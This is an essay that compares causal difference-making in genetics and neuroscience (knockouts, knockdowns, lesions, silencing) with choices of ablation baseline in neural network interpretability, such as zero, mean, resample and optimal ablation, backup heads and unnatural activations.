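Between about 1910 and 1930, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his co-workers worked out the basic rules of inheritance by breeding fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* describes one experiment in which they crossed red-eyed females with purple-eyed males. Each fly has two copies of a gene called *purple*, and its eyes are purple only if both copies are the mutant version. The offspring all had red eyes because each got a normal copy from its mother and a mutant copy from its father.

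A fly needs many genes to make red pigment. The flies in such an experiment differed in only one of them, *purple*, so that difference explained why some had red eyes and others purple. Morgan's group could work this out without knowing what genes were made of or how they affected the eye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, differences in a gene cause uniform differences in a trait only in a particular genetic and environmental context. If the flies had all carried the normal version of *purple* and differed in another pigment gene, that gene would have explained the difference in eye color.

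Some critics think biologists give genes too much credit. An organism needs the rest of its cellular machinery as much as its genes, so they consider all of these causes to be on a par, a view known as causal parity. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) tries to refute this view by answering Mill's question of what, apart from our interests, could justify calling some conditions causes and others background.

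### Causes that actually vary

Waters distinguishes causes that account for differences already present in a population from causes that would make a difference only if they varied. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, sets out his definition. Let X be a possible cause, such as which version of a gene a fly has, and Y an effect, such as its eye colour. X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if and only if:

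1. X causes Y, in the sense that an intervention on X would change Y.
2. Y actually varies among the individuals in the population.
3. X's influence on Y holds across the values that other variables actually take there.
4. The actual variation in X fully accounts for the actual variation in Y.

The fourth condition has three parts. Individuals with the same value of X must have the same value of Y. Giving every individual the X value that one of them already has must remove the differences in Y. Changing any other variable in some individuals to a value that another individual has must leave Y unchanged.

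X is merely *an* actual difference maker if its variation accounts for some of the variation in Y. Y would change if one or more individuals received an X value that another individual already has. Condition 3 is also weaker, since X's influence needs to hold over only some of the values the other variables take. Waters calls the remaining causes potential difference makers.

A bacterium makes many different RNA molecules by copying different stretches of its DNA. It needs the right enzymes to do this, but they don't vary in a way that would make the RNA sequences differ. DNA is therefore the actual difference maker for RNA sequence in bacteria, and the enzymes are potential difference makers.

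Animals, plants and fungi are more complicated because their cells cut pieces out of many RNA molecules and join what is left. This process, called splicing, can turn copies of one gene into several different RNA molecules, so the molecules that control splicing are also actual difference makers. Waters still gives DNA a special role because DNA is more specific, meaning it allows finer control over the effect. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, compares this to the difference between a dimmer and an ordinary light switch.

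### Who chooses the population?

One objection is that biologists choose which population to study, so their interests still determine which cause is special. Waters replies that choosing a population only specifies the effect they want to explain. People's interests always determine which effects they ask about, and nobody concludes from this that the causes depend on those interests.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, answers that the choice of population also restricts which alternatives the cause can be contrasted with. Having one version of a gene rather than another affects a fly's eye colour, and having a certain protein rather than lacking it might too. But the experimenter excluded the protein's absence as an alternative by choosing only flies that had the protein. Only the gene is therefore an actual difference maker in the experiment.

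Northcott is right about this, but Waters's account still explains why the geneticist's answer isn't arbitrary. If we ask why this fly has purple eyes and that one has red, the second fly supplies the contrast for both the cause and the effect. The protein can't explain the difference, since both flies have it. Once someone has chosen the flies, the facts determine the answer. But the gene has a special role only in that comparison, which someone who believes in causal parity can accept.

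A second objection is that some cases involve no variation. Matthaei and Nirenberg helped crack the genetic code by adding an artificial RNA containing only one of the four bases to the contents of broken-up cells. Biologists say that this RNA determined the protein the mixture made, although there was no other RNA sequence to compare it with. Weber adds a natural example, the precursors of red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. Waters could reply that if every cell were like this, nobody would give genes a special role. But biologists still describe RNA's role in these cases in the usual way, so they must have some unrealised alternative in mind.

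Weber therefore looks to differences that could occur, but must then decide which ones to count. When cells build proteins, transfer RNA molecules match each three-letter stretch of an RNA message to an amino acid. Changing which amino acids these molecules carry could in principle produce a different protein from the same message. If such changes count, transfer RNA would control the protein about as finely as DNA does.

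To exclude this, Weber considers only "biologically normal" interventions, meaning those that natural processes can bring about and the organism can survive. Most single mutations meet both conditions, but a change in transfer RNA would alter every protein in the cell and kill the cell. Some other mutations are also lethal, and for these Weber asks us to imagine that something else takes over the lost function. This exception is awkward because the rule requires survival.

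### Fifteen bits or none

The choice of population can also reverse which of two causes is more specific. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, measure specificity as the amount of information one gains about the effect by setting the cause:

specificity = H(E) − H(E | C set by intervention).

The specificity of a cause C is H(E), the entropy of its effect, minus the entropy that remains once someone has set C. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the effect's value is. If a cause has n equally likely states and each leads to a different effect, its specificity is log₂ n. Specificity isn't well defined without a probability for each state of the cause.

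One of their examples is *DSCAM*, a fruit fly gene active mainly in neurons. Splicing can produce 38,016 different RNA molecules from this one gene, and each can produce a different protein. The table gives their results as Weber reports them, with all the variants treated as equally likely.

| Genes compared | Specificity of splicing | Specificity of DNA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DSCAM*, among the neurons of one fly | 15.2 bits | 0 bits |
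| Its two human counterparts, with 3 variants each | 1.6 bits | 1 bit |
| About 100 vertebrate genes for related proteins, with about 150 variants each | 7.2 bits | 6.6 bits |

DNA scores zero in the first row because all of a fly's neurons have the same *DSCAM* gene. Neurons need the gene to make the protein, but it can't explain why one neuron makes a different version from another.

Weber objects that the variants are unlikely to be equally common, and that measures based on actual variation change too much from one population to the next. He prefers to count the variation that normal biological processes could produce. Mutation could change the DNA in an enormous number of ways, whereas the splicing machinery can't make more variants from the same RNA than it already does. This supports the view that DNA has the greater potential for variation. But to explain why two neurons in one fly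 make different *DSCAM* proteins, we should still look at the splicing.

### A set of prompts as a population

Waters's test for *an* actual difference maker closely matches resample ablation. In both, an experimenter gives an individual a value that another individual in the population already has and checks whether the effect changes. In a network, the individuals are runs on different prompts. In the sum of five and two, component A contributes five on both prompts, so it is only a potential difference maker across them, while B is an actual one.

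Zero ablation can also detect potential difference makers like A, because it removes a component's contribution even if no prompt does. Mean ablation is harder to classify. It removes the variation in a component, as Waters's fourth condition requires, but it may set the component to a value it never has on any prompt.

A component in a network is rarely *the* actual difference maker. Its activation varies because the prompt varies, and changing the prompt would also change the output. Several components also usually make the difference together, as splicing agents and DNA do.

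Researchers also sometimes take the replacement values from prompts other than the ones whose behaviour they want to explain. For their circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues took them from sentences with three different names. The circuit therefore contains difference makers for a mixed population, in which only some sentences repeat a name.

### Essential in which conditions?

Geneticists also study genes by disabling them. They compare the altered organism with the wild type, a standard strain used as the baseline. Despite its name, a laboratory wild type has been bred in laboratories for many generations, so it isn't a random sample from nature. The experiment measures how losing the gene affects this strain under the conditions the researchers provide.

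A gene is essential if the organism can't live or grow without it, and whether it can depends partly on the growth conditions. Suppose a yeast gene makes an enzyme that the cell needs to produce an amino acid. Without the gene, the yeast can't grow on a medium that lacks the amino acid, but it may grow well on one that contains it. Whether a gene is essential also depends on the rest of the genome. If two genes can each do the same essential job, a strain can survive losing one only if it still has the other.

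*Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) cites a finding that only 20 per cent of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in laboratory conditions. Researchers disable the genes one at a time, and a gene with a working substitute then appears dispensable, so the finding doesn't mean that yeast could do without the other 80 per cent together. In the toy circuit where either X or Y is enough, each likewise appears dispensable when a researcher noises one at a time.

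### The fish that did better without the gene

El-Brolosy and Stainier distinguish knockouts, which are genetic changes meant to abolish a gene's function, from knockdowns, which reduce the amount of its working RNA or protein. Knocking out the zebrafish gene *egfl7* did much less harm than knocking it down, although one might expect a knockout to do at least as much.

The gene codes for a protein in the material around the cells that line blood vessels. Earlier studies had found that knocking down the gene in zebrafish severely disrupted blood vessel formation, yet mice with a mutated version had no obvious defects. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues compared knockdown and mutation in zebrafish to find out why the results differed (*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, 2015).

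For the knockout, the researchers deleted four letters of DNA, which garbled the rest of the protein and cut it short. Fewer than 5 per cent of the mutant fish had a brain haemorrhage. The mutants' blood vessels otherwise looked normal, and the fish grew into fertile adults. For the knockdown, the researchers injected embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops the cell from translating a gene's RNA into protein. One nanogram reduced the amount of protein by about 80 per cent and caused severe defects in the blood vessels.

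Morpholinos can be toxic, so the injection might have caused the damage. A toxic injection should also harm mutant fish, but one that acts only by removing the protein should have no effect on them, because they don't make that protein. Rossi and colleagues bred fish that each had one mutant copy of the gene, so that about a quarter of the offspring would have two. They injected the embryos, selected those with defects, and tested their genes.

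| Dose | Embryos with defects | No mutant copies | One mutant copy | Two mutant copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 nanogram | 32 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.5 nanograms | 42 | 21 | 20 | 1 |

If the mutation gave no protection, about 8 embryos in the first group and 10 or 11 in the second should have had two mutant copies. Of ten embryos that looked normal after the lower dose, eight had two mutant copies. Toxicity therefore can't explain most of the damage. A second kind of knockdown, which stops the cell from copying the gene into RNA, also damaged the blood vessels, although it reduced the RNA by only about 60 per cent.

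The researchers then measured more than 6,000 proteins. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly between mutant and normal fish, and the mutants had over five times as much of it. RNA measurements showed that three *emilin* genes were more active in the mutants, but not after either kind of knockdown. Emilin proteins share an important section with the *egfl7* protein. When Rossi and colleagues injected embryos with RNA for Emilin2 or Emilin3 along with the morpholino, significantly fewer had circulation problems. They conclude that the extra Emilin at least partly explains why the mutants are healthy, and expect that other genes help.

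Losing the protein doesn't seem to activate the *emilin* genes, since the knockdowns removed most of it without activating them. In a follow-up, *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (2019), El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues traced this type of response to the breakdown of the faulty RNA that a mutated gene produces. Other kinds of compensation do depend on losing the protein. El-Brolosy and Stainier give the example of *Rpl22* in mice, whose protein normally suppresses a related gene. Without the protein, the related gene becomes more active and makes up for the loss.

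Both *egfl7* results are correct, but they use different contrasts. In an ordinary fish, having the usual amount of the protein rather than about a fifth of it causes healthy blood vessels rather than defective ones. Having the normal gene rather than the mutant one does not cause this difference, because a fish with the mutant gene also makes more Emilin. The knockout shows that fish can develop without the protein, but the knockdown is better evidence of what the protein does in ordinary fish.

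When and where a gene stops working can also matter. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that mice born without a working *Sirt1* gene have no obvious liver defects, while mice that lose it only in their liver cells develop fatty livers. Animals that have the mutation from the start may have compensated for it during development. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of zebrafish research, describes mutants in which older fish compensate but younger ones don't.

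### Silencing a brain area and destroying it

Neuroscientists can remove a brain area's contribution temporarily, by silencing its neurons, or permanently, by destroying them. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that silencing an area can disrupt a skill that survives the area's destruction. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began when Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting a drug and decided to see what would happen if he destroyed the area completely.

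The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get a reward. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the preferred front paw. All five rats became much worse at the task. But in an earlier study, rats could still do the task when tested 5 to 10 days after their motor cortex was destroyed. One rat went through both procedures. It had severe problems after the lowest dose of the drug but none when tested 10 days after the lesion.

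In zebra finches, the researchers studied Nif, an area that sends signals to HVC, which is essential for song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides of the brain started singing again two days later, and their songs were much as before. Another five received the drug muscimol in Nif. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as those of young birds just starting to learn, or of adults without HVC. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug injected into Nif probably hadn't spread to HVC.

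The lesioned birds hadn't sung during the two days after surgery, so they could not have relearned their songs through practice. To find out what happened during that time, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side in other birds while recording from HVC. The lesion succeeded in 4 of 11 birds. Activity in HVC immediately fell sharply, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. HVC's resting activity began to recover within hours, and the songs were back to normal by the second day. The pattern of activity during song also recovered, and by the third day it differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in such recordings.

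Otchy and colleagues modeled HVC on a computer as a chain of neuron groups, each activating the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to fire and the chain often stopped early. When the model neurons adjusted to the loss, for example by becoming easier to activate, the chain worked again. This supports the idea that HVC can produce the song by itself once it has adapted, though it doesn't prove that real neurons recover in this way.

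Silencing Nif therefore showed that HVC normally depends on input from it, whereas the lesions showed that the bird doesn't need Nif to store the song or to produce it after a period of recovery. A researcher who had only silenced Nif might have concluded that the song was stored there. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told The Scientist, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, that the study showed that suddenly manipulating one part of the brain can affect distant parts.

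Ablating part of a network resembles silencing a brain area, because the later components have no time to adapt. Khemais proved that making the change permanent by editing the weights has the same effect. The birds recovered because HVC changed after the lesion, whereas a trained network's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further. Backup heads can respond within a run, but only with their existing weights.

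The finches also illustrate Wang and colleagues' objection to zero ablation, that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones. Silencing Nif removed any information it carried, but it also removed the excitation that helps HVC neurons fire. Mean ablation is meant to remove only the information.

More training could let a network adapt to a missing component, but it doesn't closely match the lesion either, because training on the task is practice, and the rats and finches recovered without any. Training a new network without the component from the start would be more like raising a mutant fish. That network might perform well by using different components, which wouldn't show that the original network could do without the missing one.

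### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated a microprocessor running three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the rest stopped only one or two of the games.

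A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might call a transistor whose removal stopped only *Donkey Kong* a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary numbers, which aren't specific to any game. The lesion results correctly show that having that transistor rather than lacking it caused *Donkey Kong* to start rather than fail, but it is a mistake to infer that the transistor's function is to run *Donkey Kong*.

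The three games are a very small sample of what the chip can do. A transistor that seems specific to one of them might also be necessary for a fourth game, or for a program that isn't a game. The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may include some that these games don't use, or whose loss another part of the chip can cover.

Studies that test whether circuits are task-specific have the same limitation. Li and Subramani's finding that neuron circuits are specific is good evidence that the circuits for their six tasks differ. But it doesn't show that the neurons contribute to only one task, since a neuron that matters for just one of the six might perform an operation that the model also uses in many untested tasks.

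## Removing a component's information: is any baseline privileged?

Ablation is meant to show how a network performs without a component. But later layers always receive some value in place of the component's output, and the researcher has to choose that value. If one value amounted to the component's absence, there would be good reason to treat it as the right baseline.

Philosophers who define causes by what would have happened without them have a similar problem. In *The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016), McDonnell asks what it takes for an event not to occur. Suppose Suzy throws a red ball at a bottle and breaks it. On the change standard, her throw fails to occur if anything about it is different, so it would not have occurred if she had thrown a green ball instead, even though the bottle would still have broken. On the excision standard, which comes from David Lewis, we imagine history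 with the throw cut out completely, and the bottle survives. McDonnell argues that a simple theory like Lewis's needs excision for the cause and change for the effect.

But excision has to leave something behind, because a void in place of Suzy and the ball would disturb everything around it. McDonnell therefore removes only the features of the event that matter in the context, so Suzy stays where she is but doesn't throw. The counterpart in a network would be to remove a component's information without disturbing anything else.

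### The best performance without a component

Li and Janson try to do this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* by asking what is the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component. They measure performance by the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the ablated model's, averaged over the task's prompts.

Running a model "without the component" means replacing the component's value with one that carries no information about the prompt. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero and mean ablation are total, and so is resample ablation if the prompt that supplies the replacement is chosen at random. Taking the value from a matched corrupted prompt is only partial, because the two prompts share most of their words. Adding noise to an activation is also partial, because the result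 still depends on the original activation.

Replacing a component's activation can harm performance in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which either makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or conflicts with the information in other components.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference between removing a component's information and replacing it with wrong information. Their example is a classifier that uses one component to tell its two possible inputs apart, and normally gives the right label a probability of 1. If it lost the component's information and responded sensibly, it would give each label 0.5, and the KL divergence of about 0.69 would measure how much the missing information contributed. If it instead received the component's value from the other input, it would give the wrong label a probability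 of 1, and the divergence would be infinite, which overstates that contribution.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

M(X) is the full model's prediction on prompt X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, L is the loss, and E is the average over the task's prompts. There is no formula for a*, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

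No total ablation can have a lower average loss than setting the component to a*, the constant that minimizes average loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component has the constant value a on every prompt. A total ablation may use different values on different prompts, but it draws them independently of the prompts. Its average loss is therefore the average of g(a) over the values it draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). The proof requires independence because a replacement value that depended on the prompt could equal the component's original value, which would leave the loss unchanged.

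### Names and landmarks again

Li and Janson compared six replacements for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers on a task where the model names the person who receives something.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with corrupted-prompt values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value on a random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
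| Mean over the task | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over three-name sentences | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Value on a matched three-name sentence | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra loss under another total ablation comes from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation and two thirds of the loss under mean ablation. Values from matched sentences cause about as little loss as the optimal constant for the median component. But their average loss across components is more than eight times that of the optimal constant, so the gap must be much larger for some components.

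Changing a value in a network can have more effect than removing it, unlike in Suzy's case, where changing the ball did less than removing the throw. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared the two interventions in GPT-2 small on factual recall. For both groups of components it examined most closely, swapping in content from another prompt affected the output more than deleting the content did, whether deletion meant replacing it with zero or with the mean. The size of the gap depended on the deletion method.

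Li and Janson also fitted constants for everything outside a circuit, and searched for circuits that performed well with this method, optimal ablation. Their best circuit with 1,000 edges had a loss 32 per cent lower than the best one under corrupted-prompt values, and 88 per cent lower than the best one under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses about 85 per cent lower than that of the hand-found circuit.

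Li and Janson count this in their method's favour because Wang and colleagues had studied the model so thoroughly. This is weak evidence, since it depends on the original circuit being right. Fitting many constants at once could also cause the remaining components to do the task in a new way. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may rely on mechanisms the model didn't previously use, though they doubt that a model would have many such unused mechanisms for a complex task.

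For factual recall, they repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant in place of the subject's token vectors. On prompts not used for fitting, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6 per cent to 8.7 per cent with the constant and to 12.3 per cent with noise. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token of the prompt. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered the most, 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, while with noise no group recovered more than 20.2 per cent. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise.

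Li and Janson chose the constant to make restoration work as well as possible, which partly explains the higher peak. The low values in the middle layers are more persuasive, because fitting the constant this way should have raised them too.

### When the question changes

Li and Janson call their method "in a certain sense, a canonical choice". Their proof supports this for the question they ask, but other questions call for different baselines.

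In the network whose output is the sum of five and two, component A contributes 5 on every prompt. The optimal constant for A is therefore 5, and since replacing A with 5 changes nothing, A is assigned no importance. This result is right if we want to know how much information A carries about the prompt, but wrong if we want to know where most of the 7 comes from.

The best constant also depends on the task's prompts and on the loss. Suppose component B contributes 2 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones. If the two are equally common and the loss is the squared error in the output, the best constant is 1. If 90 per cent of the prompts are clean, it is 1.8, or 2 with the absolute error instead. With equal numbers of prompts and the absolute error, every constant from 0 to 2 gives the same lowest loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't determine a single baseline.

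Li and Janson also had to decide what counts as good performance. They compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's, so removing a component can never improve the score. If they had compared them with the correct answers, removing GPT-2 small's negative name movers might have counted as an improvement. They prefer the full model's predictions partly because a circuit chosen only for correct answers could leave out mechanisms that the model uses.

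Sometimes spoofing is the purpose of the experiment. To find out why a model says "Germany" rather than "America", a researcher replaces a component's value on the Merkel prompt with its value on the Biden prompt and checks whether the model answers as if the prompt were about Biden. Li and Janson's constant would remove the information about Merkel without supplying any about Biden, so the model might name neither country.

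### The effect of an average and the average effect

Mean ablation replaces an activation once, with an average. A researcher could instead try many replacements and average their effects. The two give the same result if everything after the component is linear, but they can differ if it isn't.

Suppose an activation, a, is 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, so its mean is 2. We start from a prompt on which a is 4. The table shows three ways the rest of the network might use a.

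| Output | With a = 4 | With a = 2 | With a = 0 | Drop under mean ablation | Average drop over random replacements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a − 2, but never below 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a, but never above 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Half of the random replacements put back the 4 and change nothing, and the other half put in a 0. Mean ablation doubles the apparent effect when the output has a floor and shows no effect when the output has a ceiling. Someone who used only mean ablation would conclude from the last row that the activation doesn't matter, although the output depends on whether the activation is 4 or 0.

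Both figures are correct. Using the mean compares the 4 with a value the component never has, while the average effect combines two comparisons with different results. Northcott's condition that all contrasts must agree would rule out a single verdict here.

Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the loss is the squared error, so mean ablation is then the same as optimal ablation. In a real model the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice, but on the names task it gave a lower average loss than random replacements (0.0405 compared with 0.0559).

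### When later layers make up the loss

An ablation's effect also depends on how the rest of the network responds. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its value on other prompts and recompute everything downstream.

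In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation could also disrupt later layers. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 10 to a logit would seem to add only 3.

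Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favor redundancy, but they didn't test this.

When other parts of a network compensate for an ablated layer, it is unclear whether the component responsible for the output is that layer, which has the effect in the intact network, or the parts that compensate. Optimal ablation doesn't settle this, because it also lets later layers respond. It would therefore assign no importance to a component with a perfect backup, however much that component does in ordinary use. That is correct as a measure of how much the best achievable performance falls without the component, but not of what the component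 contributes in the intact network.

A better experiment helps more than a better baseline in finding backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads by their effect when other heads are ablated too. It scores each ranking by the chance that a real backup head ranks above a head that isn't one. Across four replacement methods (zero, mean, resampling and random noise), rankings from ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 to 0.75, while the conditional rankings scored 0.94 to 0.97.

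Zeroing everything outside a circuit can also make the circuit look better than it is, because it deletes components that lower the right answer's logit, which can end up higher than in the intact model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how to read a transformer's computation directly, kept one set of circuits and replaced everything else. The model still made the same prediction in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. When the study instead replaced the components in the circuits, the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points.

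### Activations that no prompt produces

Resample ablation gives each component a value that it has on some input, but the combination of values can be unnatural. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, they include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinates, some swap will produce a point outside them.

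Three methods also produced activations in real models that were further from the natural ones than chance would explain. One adds the difference between two average activations, another rebuilds activations from sparse autoencoder features, and the third learns which part of an activation encodes a variable and swaps that part.

An unnatural activation does no harm to a claim about behaviour if the later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it. It can be misleading if it switches on a pathway that natural activations never use. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose input is four numbers, h₁ to h₄. It has three units:

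- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Any unit whose input is below zero outputs zero. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and the network answers A if the score is above zero. Class A and class B each have two natural activations. To turn a B into an A, the researchers add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

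| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A's: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

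Both shifted activations produce the answer A, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. Getting A is therefore not enough to show that the experiment has found what distinguishes the classes. In an extended version of the network, the same shift gives A in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others.

Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if we move the shifted activation to the nearest mixture of natural A's, and they take this to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural activation. However, the nearest mixture is the average in the last row, which no input produces either, and which the network doesn't treat as an A. The example is therefore also a reason to be careful about using averages as baselines.

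Their remedy applies to methods that learn which part of an activation to swap. It adds a training penalty for the distance between the altered activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned swap worked better on classes not seen in training.

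Grant and colleagues call this an initial step. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and it can't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They also have no general test for which departures are harmful, because that depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

A stricter requirement that every altered state be natural would rule out almost all ablation. Li and Janson observe that an activation can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any change produces a combination that never occurs naturally. They suggest that one could train a network to treat a particular value, such as zero, as meaning that a component is missing. Zero would then be privileged, but the network would be a different one, and training it to cope with missing parts would encourage redundancy.

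### The older dispute about inputs

Researchers had the same dispute about a model's inputs before they had it about its components. Attribution methods divide a model's output among its input features, such as the words of a text or the pixels of an image. According to Li and Janson, researchers used zero, mean and resample ablation in this setting first.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, needs a baseline input. It averages the output's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. A feature's attribution is this average multiplied by the feature's total change from the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the baseline.

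This property, called completeness, doesn't determine the baseline. If we treat A and B in the sum of five and two as input features, a baseline of zeros gives A an attribution of 5 and B an attribution of 2. Using the corrupted prompt as the baseline gives them 0 and 2. The attributions add up to 7 with the first baseline and 2 with the second, and both totals are correct.

Shapley values come from the theory of how to share the gains of cooperation. They add features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in output that each feature brings. Four axioms single them out:

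- The attributions add up to the total.
- Interchangeable features get equal shares.
- A feature that never changes the result gets nothing.
- If two results are added together, so are their attributions.

Anyone applying these axioms must first decide what the output is when only some features are known. Marginal replacement draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, while conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the known ones.

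Suppose a model outputs its first feature and does not use its second. In the data, the two features are always equal: both are 0 half the time and both are 1 half the time. We want to explain an output of 1.

| Features known | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal replacement gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0. Conditional replacement gives each 0.25, because knowing the second feature is enough to predict the output. Both results satisfy all four axioms. Marginal replacement shows which feature the model uses, but it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as a 1 with a 0. Conditional replacement avoids those inputs, but gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

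Conditional replacement would be of little use inside a network. If the other activations almost determine a component's value, a replacement sampled conditional on them will mostly reproduce the original value.

### One right baseline, or one for each question?

A network can perform only one computation without there being one right baseline. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network has a single ideal explanation for a given range of inputs, and that an explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's. We can accept this without accepting a single baseline. For example, we know the compiled transformer's program, but the program doesn't determine whether the position information belongs in the circuit.

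More plausibly, each question has its own right baseline. If we want to know what a model can do without a component's information, a proof supports optimal ablation. To find out what distinguishes two prompts, we should use their activations. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when models learn to reason, deliberately uses zero ablation to find out what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely. It claims only that the heads are necessary in that sense.

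On this view the choice of baseline isn't arbitrary, but the researcher has to ask a question precise enough to settle it. McDonnell thinks everyone who treats causes as difference makers has to do this. Lewis has to say what it is for an event not to occur, contrastivists have to say which contrast is relevant, and those who use causal models have to say which values a variable could take. In McDonnell's view, each of these approaches has moved the problem without solving it. Li and Janson move it to the choice of task and loss.

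A baseline can also be privileged by agreement. The benchmark *MIB* fixes a counterfactual input for every prompt so that everyone who submits a circuit answers the same question. Mueller and colleagues say that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name at all.

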